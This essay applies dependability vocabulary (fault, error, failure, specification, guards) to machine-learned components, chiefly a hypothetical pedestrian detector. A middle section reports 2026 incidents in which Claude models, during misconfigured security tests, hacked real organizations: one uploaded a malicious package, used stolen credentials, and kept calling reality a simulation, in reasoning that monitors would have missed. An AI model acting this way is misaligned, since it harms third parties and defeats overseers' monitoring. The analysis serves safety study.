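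These documents are still changing. ISO/PAS 8800 has been listed for revision since February 2026, according to ISO's stage code. Jama Software (2025), a vendor of engineering tools, expected ISO/IEC TS 22440 to replace the general guidance on AI and functional safety that ISO/PAS 8800 draws on.

### One chain through two systems

*Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*, from the safety certification company UL Solutions, illustrates the causal model in ISO/PAS 8800 with a training set that has no examples of one kind of animal. When that animal steps onto the road, the model fails to recognize it. UL Solutions calls the animal's presence the triggering condition and traces the insufficiency to the specification of the data. An engineer who looks for faults in code, data and settings would also blame the gap in the training data, but would call the gap itself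 the fault.

Both can be right because two systems are involved, as in OpenAI's sycophantic update. Here they are the car and the supplier's development process, which includes the people, the data and the training program, and whose function is to deliver a good detector.

In the development process, the shortage of wheelchair images is a fault. Training activates it and produces weights that do badly on wheelchair users at dusk. These weights are an error in the state of the process, which a test with enough such images could still expose. If the supplier ships the detector with this weakness, the development process has failed. In the car, the weakness is a dormant fault. When a wheelchair user appears at dusk, the fault becomes active, the detector gives a low score (the error), and the car does not brake (the failure).

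Each party can use the distinction to see what it can do. The supplier can correct the data and retrain the model. The carmaker may have no access to the data, but it can add radar or lower the car's speed at dusk. Skoglund and colleagues divide remedies in a similar way, with engineers changing the safety requirements, the dataset, the model or the development process depending on the root cause.

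This view also helps with misses that depend only on the random starting weights. No one can point to a fault in the development process that explains why this detector misses this man. But the carmaker can treat the delivered model's inability to detect him as a fault of the product, just as a chip can have a defect even though the factory followed every procedure.

### Where the error is

An error should come between the fault and the failure, but engineers disagree about where to look for it, and the standards don't settle the matter. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows a software engineering vocabulary in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the form it takes in the software. In that usage, an annotator who mislabels an image commits an error, which comes before the fault. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023)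 quotes ISO 26262, which defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed or observed value and the true or specified one. The 2004 paper defines an error more loosely, as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.

That last definition lets an engineer look for the error inside the network. As an image passes through the layers, each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, which are part of the system's state. When the detector misses a wheelchair user, something in these numbers has presumably gone wrong before the final score. An engineer who could recognize it could stop the mistake before it left the network. But nobody has specified what the activations should be, so there is no true value to compare them with. Burton mentions methods that flag unusual activations, but these aren't necessarily wrong, and the methods can miss errors that look normal.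 For example, a detector might process a wheelchair user with activations that are entirely normal for an empty road.

The output is easier to check. In testing, engineers compare it with the label. On the road, where there is no label, they can compare it with radar data or check whether it is plausible, since a pedestrian who was there a tenth of a second ago can't have vanished. A wrong output is a failure if the system boundary is drawn around the detector, but if the boundary is drawn around the whole car, the output is an error that the car may still correct.

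Czarnecki and Kuwajima add that a single wrong output is often harmless. If the detector misses a person in one video frame and finds the person in the next, the car can make up for the delay by braking harder. Collisions are caused by a pattern of misses over time, which they call a *hazardous error sequence*. Suppose the car fails to brake in time only after five misses in a row. If each frame carried an independent 40% chance of a miss, this would happen in 0.4⁵, or about 1%, of encounters. But successive frames show the same person in the same light, so a detector that misses the person in one frame will probably miss them in the next as well. The true figure could therefore be far higher, and an engineer can't work it out from the per-frame miss rate alone.

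Comparison with the truth is also harder for the components that use the detector's output to predict where people will move and to plan the car's path. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that neither prediction nor planning has a ground truth. A prediction can be bad because it leaves out a likely future, even if that future does not happen.

In agents built on language models, errors can also appear in the text the agent writes. An agent works in steps, and at each step the model reads the text it has written so far, including its reasoning, so the text is both an output and part of the state. Suppose an agent writes "the backup is complete" when the backup has failed, and several steps later relies on that sentence and deletes the original files. The false sentence is an error in the 2004 sense, because it is a part of the agent's state that comes between the cause and the damage. Unlike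 an activation, it is in plain English, so a person or program can compare it with the backup log. But this makes only written errors detectable, and a model may act on something it never wrote down. A monitor that reads the agent's text may also accept the false sentence.

### The Anthropic incidents of 2026

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine to find a piece of secret information. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

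In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which reached the internet, registered an account with a public software repository and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, although it had clear evidence that they were real.

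If the system is the model alone, two faults were involved. The misconfiguration was external, operational, human-made and apparently accidental. The internal fault was a disposition to discount evidence that the surroundings were real, combined with a willingness to do harm in pursuit of the task. Anthropic calls these "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". They are development faults, because the model had them when training ended, and they persist until someone changes the weights. In the 2004 vocabulary, the disposition is a vulnerability. If the system is the whole test setup, both faults are internal, and Anthropic and its partner share responsibility for them.

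Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. If so, the misconfiguration was necessary in these cases, but there is separate evidence for the internal fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another test, by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet and it also took unauthorized actions there.

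Anthropic changed its diagnosis between July and September. It first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It then ran experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and made it clearer that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions without the earlier part of the record. These copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

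The second experiment bears on where the error was, because the copies had the same weights and saw the same evidence but had not read the earlier record, in which the model kept describing the environment as simulated. The false belief may have been in that text and affected how the model interpreted each new result. But the text can't fully explain the error, since the model often noted that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. Analyses of activations weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and found that they would have missed this incident because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

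The other models had different weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real, wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the internet, and stopped when it found out otherwise. Anthropic thinks the model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. A single label such as "disregard for reality" would fit Mythos 5 but not Opus 4.7, which instead needed to ask whether it had permission.

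Anthropic searched the model's training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Examples appeared in records of reinforcement learning, but they did not become more frequent during training. The company can therefore describe the fault in the product fairly well, but it has not identified the fault in the development process.

### Explaining wrong outputs or renaming them

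"The detector missed the man because of an insufficiency" can be as empty an explanation as the one in Molière's last play, where a would-be doctor says that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. ISO's definitions make this problem likely because they define a functional insufficiency partly by its effects. It leads "by definition" to hazardous behavior or to an inability to deal with foreseeable misuse, and until engineers have established that it does, they may call it only a "potential" insufficiency. Someone who learns that a missed pedestrian resulted from a functional insufficiency therefore learns little more than that nothing had broken.

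*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) shows how this reasoning can become circular in practice. The framework runs an autonomous system through simulated scenarios. It counts a scenario as a triggering condition if the system violates a safety constraint at any point during the run, because the violation exposes a "functional gap". But it identifies that gap from the results of the same run. It therefore uses one violation to identify both the weakness and its trigger, so neither label explains the violation. Engineers can still use the recorded scenario to retest the system after changing it.

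Engineers can avoid circular reasoning by naming the condition before they look at the outputs. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) does this for a detector that uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It takes a list of triggering conditions and tests the detector against its performance target in each separately. The results can then disprove a claim that the detector is weak in a certain condition.

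The pedestrian detector's weakness can pass such a test. Suppose engineers collect 200 new images of wheelchair users at dusk, and the detector again misses about 80. It misses almost nobody when they photograph the same people at noon, or other pedestrians at dusk. When they darken the noon images of wheelchair users, the detector's scores fall. The engineers now know that the combination of wheelchair and low light causes the misses, and they can predict failures on new images. They still don't know what happens inside the network, but they can use what they know, just as people used opium for sleep long before they knew about receptors in the brain.

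New tests partly support Anthropic's diagnosis of Mythos 5. Its researchers built the tests with features of the incidents, including a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action there about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A disposition that appears in a new setting, and to different degrees in different models, is more than a new name for the original event. But the researchers designed these tests after studying the incidents and ran them in simulations, so the tests can't show how often a model would behave this way in a real environment.

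The other 20 misses in the detector's test are harder to explain this way. Suppose they have nothing visible in common. One shows a woman by a hedge, another a boy with a kite, and another a man in an ordinary coat on an ordinary street. We could say that the model has an insufficiency for each, triggered by exactly that image. But we could say the same of any wrong output from any model, and it wouldn't help us predict whether the model will fail on the next image. Grouping similar failures might reveal a hidden pattern, but until it does, "insufficiency" only means that the model got these images wrong.

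An empty explanation may be enough for some purposes. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyzes an emergency braking system with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back through its possible causes. The tree includes insufficient performance of the learned component, alongside random hardware failures, as a *basic event*, a cause that the analyst does not trace any further. The analyst gives it a share of the permitted probability of failure without asking why the model goes wrong. The analyst can legitimately stop there, just as a repair shop can stop at the bad circuit board. The analysis helps a carmaker decide whether it needs a second sensor, but it doesn't help a supplier improve the detector.

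Even a weakness that engineers can predict and reproduce is a weakness only by comparison with what the model ought to do. The detector's specification set a limit of 1% misses overall, and the detector met it. The carmaker can call its record with wheelchair users insufficient only by appealing to an unwritten requirement.

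## The view that a trained model has no fault to find, because its behavior was never specified

If nobody specified how well the detector should do with wheelchair users, it may be a mistake to call anything in it faulty, because a fault seems to require a departure from something intended. The bank's program was meant to follow the calendar, which gives one right answer for every pair of dates. Nobody can write a comparable rule for deciding which grids of brightness values show a pedestrian, so engineers train a network instead.

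The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) therefore advises engineers to avoid the term "model bug" and to ask how well a model fits the problem, rather than whether it is correct.

### The model as a specification

Kästner compares two functions in a program. One computes tax deductions, and its documentation cites part of the tax code. Another programmer could test it without knowing anything else about the system. The other function transcribes speech, and its one line of documentation says that it returns the text spoken in the audio file. That line describes the task, but a tester can't tell from it which transcripts are acceptable or how many wrong words are too many.

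Programmers normally reject a function if one test output is wrong, but nobody would reject a cancer-detection model because it misclassified one scan. This is because the tester has no general description of what the model should do. Kästner adds that randomness is not the reason, since most trained models always give the same output for the same input. He likens a trained model to Newton's laws, which give wrong answers near the speed of light but are accurate enough for everyday use.

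Kästner then compares machine learning with *requirements engineering*, the work of finding out what users need and describing a program that would provide it. Requirements engineers interview people and write a specification, and programmers write code to match. Engineers can *verify* the code by comparing it with the specification, but they have to *validate* the specification by asking whether it suits the users' needs. Training resembles the interviews more than the coding, because it also goes from particular examples to a general rule. So he suggests that one can regard the trained model as the specification and the software that runs it as the implementation. Anthropic's engineers relied on much the same relation when they checked their servers against the model the servers were meant to run.

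On this view, a score of 0.3 for a wheelchair user at dusk can't violate the specification, because it is part of the specification. Engineers can still ask whether the specification is good by checking whether the training data was representative, much as a requirements engineer asks whether they interviewed the right people. Kästner concedes that validation is harder for a model, since people generally can't read weights the way they read a requirements document.

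### Underspecification

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK's nuclear regulator, says the specification is in the training data. Designers usually state a broad requirement, such as identifying the humans in an image. Developers then collect examples that meet it, and these examples determine what the model does. Adelard expects the examples to differ from the designers' intentions in places.

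The detector therefore has three possible specifications.

| Possible specification | Can the model depart from it? | The 80 missed wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|
| The carmaker's written order | Yes, by missing more than 1% of all pedestrians | Within the limit |
| The training data | Yes, but only on the images in it | Not covered, since these are test images |
| The trained model | No | In line with it by definition |

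The detector has not departed from its specification by any of the three, and this is the best argument that it has no fault.

The written order is *underspecified*, meaning that very different detectors would satisfy it equally well. It allows 100 misses in the 10,000 test images but doesn't restrict which ones, so there are about 6.5 × 10²⁴¹ possible sets of misses. Most of these sets include about two of the 200 wheelchair users at dusk, but in some, every miss is a wheelchair user at dusk.

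Adelard calls the notion of a fault in an AI component "contestable" because the component's behavior comes largely from data rather than from an engineered design. It uses "error" for any behavior that does not meet the design intent, which would be a failure of the component in the 2004 vocabulary. But it finds even "error" hard to apply where the intended behavior is underspecified. An AI system may reach its goal by an unexpected route, and its first steps may look like a malfunction, so an operator who intervenes might be preventing an accident or disrupting a good plan.

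### Causes, pathologies and symptoms

For such cases Adelard borrows terms from medicine. A *pathology* is an unwanted behavior of the AI, such as hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but false output. It can result in an AI error, which can cause the whole system to fail. *Causes* are problems in the algorithm, data or software that result from gaps in development or assurance. *Symptoms* are observable signs of a pathology in the output or the user interface. A person or another component has to diagnose the pathology from its symptoms, but some pathologies have none, as when a wrong answer looks entirely plausible to an operator.

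Most of the scheme translates into the 2004 vocabulary.

| Adelard's term | Nearest 2004 term | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Fault in the development process | Only 60 of 60,000 training images show wheelchair users at dusk |
| Pathology | Dormant fault in the model, in some cases | A tendency to give such people low scores |
| AI error | Failure of the component | A score of 0.3 |
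| Symptom | Sign by which someone detects an error | A figure that flickers on and off on the driver's display |
| System failure | Failure | The car does not brake |

Avižienis and colleagues would call a pathology without symptoms a *latent* error, meaning one that is present but undetected. If an operator mistakes a good but unusual plan for a malfunction, that is a false alarm.

"Pathology" is the hardest term to place because Adelard's examples are of different kinds. A hallucination is a wrong output, so it is a failure of the model. Data drift is a change in the model's surroundings that makes the inputs differ from the training data but leaves the weights unchanged. A classifier that is biased toward a wrong output because it uses the wrong features of the input has a lasting weakness, which is a dormant fault. Adelard itself says that one can consider pathologies a "vulnerability".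 "Cause" also covers different kinds of things. A gap in development may produce a weakness, but a gap in assurance only explains why nobody found it. Pai complained of the same confusion in Microsoft's list of failure modes.

The medical terms are still useful to a control room operator, who has to respond to a strange recommendation before anyone has settled what the model should have recommended, just as a doctor can treat a fever before knowing its cause. But the scheme still needs an intended function. A pathology is an *unwanted* behavior, so whoever diagnoses one must already have some idea of what people wanted from the system.

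The software engineer Mary Shaw, in *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), calls it "appalling" to describe the mistakes of generative AI as hallucinations, because the word likens software to a person and makes plain errors look like quirks. Shaw's objection applies less to Adelard than to most others who use the word, since Adelard traces every pathology to something that developers or assessors left undone.

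### Errors that nobody answers for

If a model has no faults, its supplier may not be to blame for what it does. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) examine this consequence in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author, had warned in 1996 that programmers could avoid blame by calling bugs inevitable. Cooper and colleagues think this excuse has become more plausible, because many experts would now call misclassification a feature of machine learning rather than a bug.

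They imagine a model for detecting skin cancer whose developers expect it to be right 94% of the time. If it reaches that accuracy, the developers can say that they expected the mistakes. If it does much worse, they can blame a "bug", in the vague sense of something that happens to software. A patient whose cancer the model missed may get no better answer in the first case than in the second.

The view that models have no faults can be convenient for suppliers and still be true, but the supplier's defense has a weak step. A promised accuracy of 94% implies that about six patients in a hundred will get a wrong result, but not that any particular mistake was unavoidable. If more training images would have prevented most of the misses among wheelchair users at dusk, those misses were avoidable, even though the total was exactly what the contract allowed. Cooper and colleagues also point out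 that when better debugging tools appear, a mistake that people used to excuse as inevitable can start to look like negligence.

### What people can specify

Machine learning researchers have sometimes used the word "bug" for problems in trained models. Google DeepMind (2019) described methods for "identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models", including adversarial testing and formal verification. The company wanted models to perform acceptably even in the worst case, whereas the usual test on held-out data measures only average performance.

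Looking for bugs in this sense requires something to check the model against, and Kästner's own book supplies it. Engineers who can't write the whole rule can often write part of it. One kind of partial specification is an *invariant* that links the model's outputs for two related inputs. Its general form is

for every input x: h(f(x)) = f(g(x))

Here f is the model, g changes the input in some way, and h describes how the output should change in response. For a model that scores how positive a sentence is, from 0 to 1, g might turn "the room is clean" into "the room is not clean", and h would turn a score s into 1 − s. For the pedestrian detector, g could be a left-right mirror, and h would leave the score alone:

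for every image x: f(x) = f(mirror(x))

Suppose a pedestrian detector gives 0.8 to an image of a woman walking left and 0.3 to its mirror image. With a threshold of 0.5, it finds her in one and misses her in the other. Either both images show a pedestrian or neither does, so an engineer needs no labels to know that one of the answers is wrong. The detector has departed from something its makers intended, even though nobody could write the rule for recognizing pedestrians. Invariants like this one are weak, however, because a detector that scored every image 0 would satisfy it without finding any pedestrians.

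An invariant can also reveal a problem when every output is right. Radiology images may carry a corner label identifying the scanner. If a hospital uses one scanner mainly for patients who probably have cancer, a model could do very well on that hospital's images by reading the label. Kästner calls this being right for the wrong reason, and suggests cropping out the label to see whether the predictions change. If they do, most engineers would say that something is wrong with the model. In the 2004 vocabulary, the reliance on the label is a dormant fault, which using the model at another hospital could activate. The word "fit" is less useful here, because the model fits the first hospital's data very well.

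So a model's behavior is partly specified. How much of it is specified depends on the task and on how much effort people have put into writing down the parts they know.

### Function and specification

The 2004 definitions don't require even a partial specification. Failure depends on the system's intended function, and people can intend something they couldn't put into writing. For example, someone who commissions a portrait can see that it looks like somebody else, even if they couldn't describe exactly what would make it a likeness.

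The 2004 paper also assumes that specifications sometimes contain faults, which may be omissions, misinterpretations, unwarranted assumptions, inconsistencies or typing mistakes. Users may recognize the resulting failure only afterward, from its consequences, and the paper acknowledges that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

Kästner's proposal fits into this scheme. If the trained model is the specification and it gives low scores to people the system is supposed to detect, then it describes the system's function badly, which is a specification fault. Avižienis and colleagues, like Kästner, call the checking of a specification "validation". An engineer who followed either account would examine the same data and run much the same tests. The two accounts disagree about whether to call what the tests uncover a fault.

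Hand-written programs have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. Kästner acknowledges that comprehensive specifications are rare in practice, and Shaw explains that much of what people need from a system is tacit. She once visited a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room. It gave the operators less control than they had expected, because they were used to noticing trouble from a new smell or a change of sound as they walked around. People discovered the need for those signals only after the room was in use. Shaw therefore wants engineers to aim for "sufficient correctness", a standard that depends on what the software is for and what happens if it fails.

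Learned models do differ from such systems in one respect. The plant's engineers could have described the missing signals once they knew about them, but the supplier can write down that wheelchair users matter and still have no rule for recognizing one in an image. We can call the misses failures under the 2004 definitions, but those definitions don't provide the rule.

### Who decides what the fault is

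Defenders of the taxonomy can also point out that it defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, so identifying one depends on someone's judgment. Shaw gives an example from semiconductor manufacturing, where users of a component depended on data that its developer considered private. If such users find a bug and compensate for it, correcting the bug makes their results wrong. The developer and the users would then disagree about whether the original code or the correction was the fault.

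An article in Communications of the ACM makes a similar point about bugs in general, that what counts as one depends on the context and on "who is empowered to decide". Clients with money or people with technical knowledge often have the most influence. Avižienis and colleagues expected that when a mistake has cost money or lives, a board of inquiry or a court might have to decide whether it resulted from incompetence.

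Each of the detector's 100 misses is a failure, but whether they add up to a dependability failure depends on what the parties agreed to accept. The overall miss rate of 1% is within the limit. The 40% rate for wheelchair users at dusk is a dependability failure only if someone judges that the agreement covered them as a group. The carmaker might say that it did, because it ordered a detector for pedestrians and never meant to accept one that misses 40% of some group of them. The supplier might answer that it promised only an overall rate and met it.

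If the carmaker is right, the detector has suffered a dependability failure, and the written limit of 1% did not properly express the agreement. The supplier's reading implies instead that the agreement itself was inadequate. The 2004 paper also covers this case, since the specification of acceptable failures can contain faults, such as an incomplete description of the environment where people will use the system. The carmaker's reading seems more natural, since hardly anyone would knowingly have agreed to the supplier's. The order needs correcting on either reading, and the argument is mostly about who should pay for a new detector.

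Had the carmaker required a miss rate of at most 1% for every group, it would also have had to specify which groups count. The limit would allow two misses among the 200 wheelchair users at dusk in the test. But if the test includes five wheelchair users at dusk in the rain, a single miss among them is a rate of 20%. If each person counts as a group, any miss is a rate of 100%, and only a perfect detector satisfies the order. Someone has to choose the groups, because the test results don't determine them. Kästner warns that figures for very small groups are unreliable, and he would choose groups according to what matters in the application, including fairness and rare but important cases.

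Avižienis and colleagues also count unjustifiably high requirements as specification faults, because they raise costs and can cause a project to fail. They mention a planned replacement for the US air traffic control system, whose specification at first allowed a complete outage of only 3 seconds per year. A new contract in 1994 allowed 5 minutes.

### Does the vocabulary explain anything?

A critic could object that nothing that happens to a trained model could then show that the vocabulary doesn't apply, so the vocabulary predicts nothing. Under this defense, every unwanted event counts as a failure, even if people dispute it, and a fault is whatever somebody judges to be the cause. If the written specification conflicts with what people wanted, we call that a specification fault, and otherwise we call the weakness in the model a development fault.

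The taxonomy can't be refuted, but that would be a serious objection only to a theory of why systems fail. The 2004 paper offers a classification, which is useful if different labels lead people to do different things.

By that standard, the vocabulary is useful in the case of the missed wheelchair users, because diagnosing a training fault leads to different actions and expectations than diagnosing a specification fault. Suppose the carmaker diagnoses a training fault at this supplier. The supplier retrains with more images, and the misses fall. The carmaker then sends the same order to a second supplier for another model of car. If the order was also at fault, the second detector may well meet its 1% limit while missing, say, most children in Halloween costumes. Someone who had diagnosed a specification fault would have expected this kind of trouble and changed the order first.

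Calling the cause a fault is much less useful for the 20 scattered misses, such as the boy with the kite, where "insufficiency" would help engineers just as much. For these misses, it is better to follow Kästner's advice and ask whether 20 in 9,800 are few enough for the purpose. The carmaker can answer that without deciding what was wrong with the model in each case.

The view that a trained model has no fault to find is therefore persuasive for isolated wrong outputs but weak for patterns of them. A pattern gives people a standard to compare the model with, even if they write that standard only after seeing the results. The pattern is also often what matters most to the people it affects, since a wheelchair user who crosses the road every evening faces the 40% rate rather than the 1% average.

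### Published behavior specifications

Developers of language models have begun to write down how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec is one such document, and the sycophantic version of GPT-4o violated it. Without the document, users and the company could have argued about whether the model's flattery was a defect or a matter of taste, but OpenAI had stated in advance how it intended the model to behave. The no-fault view depends on there being no such specification.

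The nearest equivalent in the 2004 paper is a *security policy*, a set of constraints that an organization or a computer system must obey. Avižienis and colleagues call it a partial specification. It doesn't describe everything the system should do, but they count any breach of it as a security failure. They add that a breach may show that the system failed, or that the policy described the intended security badly. They also describe hierarchies of policies, for example for a company, its information systems department, and the computers in that department. A language model can be subject to a similar hierarchy, with the developer's document at the top, then the instructions of a business that builds a product on the model, then the user's requests.

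A written specification also makes testing easier. Testers can turn a rule against flattery into pairs of messages in which a user proposes the same bad plan, once proudly and once doubtfully, and check that the model assesses the plan the same way both times. This is the kind of invariant Kästner describes, applied to a behavior that no one could define completely. He notes that developers can use such examples for training as well as testing. OpenAI had a written rule against flattery but no release check for it, so the rule did not stop the update.

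People must still judge whether a reply is flattering or merely kind, and two careful readers may disagree. A rule against flattery also doesn't settle how many flattering replies in a thousand are acceptable, and without such a figure there is no agreed point at which individual failures add up to a dependability failure. The detector's order, by contrast, specified a precise rate but not which failures mattered.

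A behavior specification describes how a model should behave, but it does not determine that behavior as source code determines a program's. OpenAI's engineers could tell from the specification that the sycophantic replies were failures, but they had to look for the fault among the reward signals used in training. If a developer decides that the specification is wrong and rewrites a paragraph, the weights do not change, and the model behaves as before until someone retrains it or changes its instructions.

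## The view that the model must be presumed faulty and the system built to cope

A carmaker can assume that its detector will sometimes miss people and design the rest of the car to cope, without waiting for engineers to agree on whether the detector has a fault, an insufficiency or a poor fit. Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International recommend this approach for AI components in general. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), they call it the *dependability perspective*. They argue that engineers should trust learned components as little as possible and surround them with simpler components that there is good reason to trust.

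### Why training gives too little understanding

*Assurance* means justifying a claim that a system will cause a given harm very rarely, say no more than once in a million demands. Testing alone can't justify such a claim for the most critical systems, because it would take far too many tests. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants therefore also study the design until they have good reason to believe it contains few or no faults. From that they infer that failures will be rare.

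Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide the traditional assurance process into eight steps. Engineers describe the system's environment, state what the system should do, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that these deal with the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, verify that the specification and the finished system meet the safety requirements, and set out the argument in an *assurance case*. Machine learning makes specification and verification difficult because nobody knows in enough detail how a trained model works. The earlier steps are also hard for a general-purpose model, because its developers don't know where people will use it.

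Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft that resulted from poor verification. They blame accidents on inadequate safety requirements, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. If they are right, machine learning undermines verification, the step that has worked best in aviation, without improving the weakest step, which is setting safety requirements.

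### Four states and the strategies between them

Bloomfield and Rushby use a diagram with four states: OK, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. Each dependability strategy tries to block or encourage certain transitions between states. The table applies the diagram to a car with the pedestrian detector and adds their verdict on each strategy for machine learning.

| Transition | Strategy | Example | Verdict for machine learning |
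|---|---|---|---|
| OK → error | Fault avoidance tries to prevent it | The detector gives a wheelchair user a score of 0.3 | Cannot be the main strategy |
| Error → OK | Fault tolerance | Radar finds her and the car slows down as usual | The key strategy, if the safety requirements are clear |
| Error → safe failure → OK | Failure management | The car stops dead in the road, and someone drives it away | Important where some failures are acceptable |
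| Unsafe failure → OK | Resilience | After a collision, the carmaker changes the design | Only for harms that people can bear |

In the 2004 paper, fault avoidance covers prevention and removal. Forecasting has no arrow of its own, but it would estimate how often the system follows each arrow.

*The SHIP Safety Case Approach* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1995) contains an earlier version of the diagram, from work on industrial plant. It had a fifth state, "perfect", for a program without faults, and counted a program with a dormant fault as OK. Engineers could argue that a system was safe by showing that it was probably perfect, that it recovered from errors or failed safely, or that it had seldom failed dangerously in use. The newer diagram omits the perfect state, and in Bloomfield and Rushby's view nobody could show that a large neural network was free of faults.

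Proponents of this view welcome fault avoidance through better training, which makes errors rarer, but they don't think it can justify a claim that dangerous errors stay below some very low rate.

Tolerance needs clear safety requirements because something has to detect that the system has entered the error state. Nobody can write the rule for recognizing a pedestrian, but the check can often use an easier rule. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a drone with a learned controller is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can take over at the edge, so nobody has to specify good flying. These are *guards*, components that check another component's behavior while it runs and step in when necessary.

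A guard can also check a computer program or a schedule that a model produced, however the model arrived at it. Guarding an agent that does general office work is much harder. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, concede that correctness in such work is hard to specify or check, and that people tend to recognize it only when they see it.

Resilience suits new technologies that people can learn to use by trial and error, but not systems whose failure would be irreversible, although its methods can still help people notice near misses in those systems. None of the strategies gives assurance for a system that is too dangerous to be allowed to fail and too capable for any guard to check. In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby answered that such systems were remote and that the urgent danger came from AI only a little more powerful than what was then available.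 That is a forecast about technology, which their argument for guards doesn't support.

### Why the place of the fault matters little

A guard responds to a dangerous output, whatever caused it. The detector's score of 0.3 might come from too few training images, a preprocessing bug, or nothing that anyone would call a mistake. If the radar finds the wheelchair user in time, the car slows down in all three cases. The carmaker can therefore argue that the car is safe without determining what is wrong with the detector.

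Engineers worked this way with bought-in software long before they had to deal with neural networks. In *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome summarize a 2001 study for Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Such software often arrives as a black box with little documentation. They advise engineers to work out how it could fail dangerously, then isolate it, restrict the features that other programs can use, check its results, or add an external interlock. Engineers can instead produce evidence that it fails rarely enough to need no such defenses.

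Their example is DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises factories on handling explosive dusts. It ran on Microsoft Windows, which its makers noted might fail to display something or to open a file. They relied on the user to notice the crash or freeze, rather than looking for faults in Windows themselves. A fault in the programming tools could do more harm by silently producing wrong code, so they analysed the code separately and tested it extensively. When Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2003) examined existing software for a new safety application, they likewise aimed mainly to gain confidence that it suited the new use, not to find faults.

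The comparison with bought-in software is limited because learned models are harder to inspect. An assessor who needs more evidence about a bought-in program can ask for the source code and read it, but a carmaker would learn very little from a detector's weights, even if the supplier handed over all of them. This is a reason to rely on guards even more for learned models, but it also leaves the carmaker with less to fall back on if the guards are poor.

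Where the fault lies still matters for two reasons. If the detector and its guard learned from the same images, one gap in the data can make both fail. The guard also cannot catch a fault in the safety requirements, because it enforces them. If the carmaker had forgotten that people use wheelchairs on roads, it might have installed a guard that checks only for walking figures.

### The trustworthiness perspective

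The opposing view is that a model can earn trust through careful training, analysis and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the *trustworthiness perspective*, although dependability engineers normally treat "trustworthy" and "dependable" as synonyms. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe the contrast as "safe AI" versus "safe use of AI".

Much of the work on the car standards belongs on this side. Hawkins's traffic-sign example, published in 2025, gives the network its own detection target, so that evidence about the network can directly support the case that the car is safe. Burton's contract does the same for a pedestrian detector. This approach is attractive because a better detector picks up danger sooner and lets the car slow down gently, whereas a guard acts late and can only limit the damage.

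A more ambitious program is "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. They want "high-assurance quantitative guarantees" about an AI system's behavior, based on a formal safety specification, a mathematical model of the world, and a verifier that checks one against the other. Bloomfield and Rushby object that this covers only three of their eight steps. It omits the search for hazards and the check that the safety requirements deal with them, which they consider among the most failure-prone parts of the process. The proposal is therefore incomplete, though its three parts may still be possible.

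Anthropic's tests after the 2026 incidents give some support to each side. The later models did much better than Claude Mythos 5, so a developer can evidently improve its models' behavior. But the later models' rate of about 30% falls far short of assurance, even allowing for the fact that the tests were designed to provoke the behavior. According to Anthropic, the incidents also depended on a misconfigured test environment, which engineers could have corrected without retraining any model.

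Bloomfield and Rushby see the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum of how much *credit* the safety argument gives to the learned component. At the dependability end it gives none, so the argument would still hold if the detector missed everyone. At the other end the argument rests entirely on the detector. In between, a carmaker might credit the detector with finding most people, so that an emergency brake seldom has to act, and rely on the brake for the rest.

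How much assurance a model needs depends on the stakes. Bloomfield and Rushby associate weak, modest and strong assurance with failure rates of roughly 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred would not earn even weak assurance that it finds pedestrians. But the same error rate might be acceptable in a model that sorts photographs, and then testing the model itself could be sufficient.

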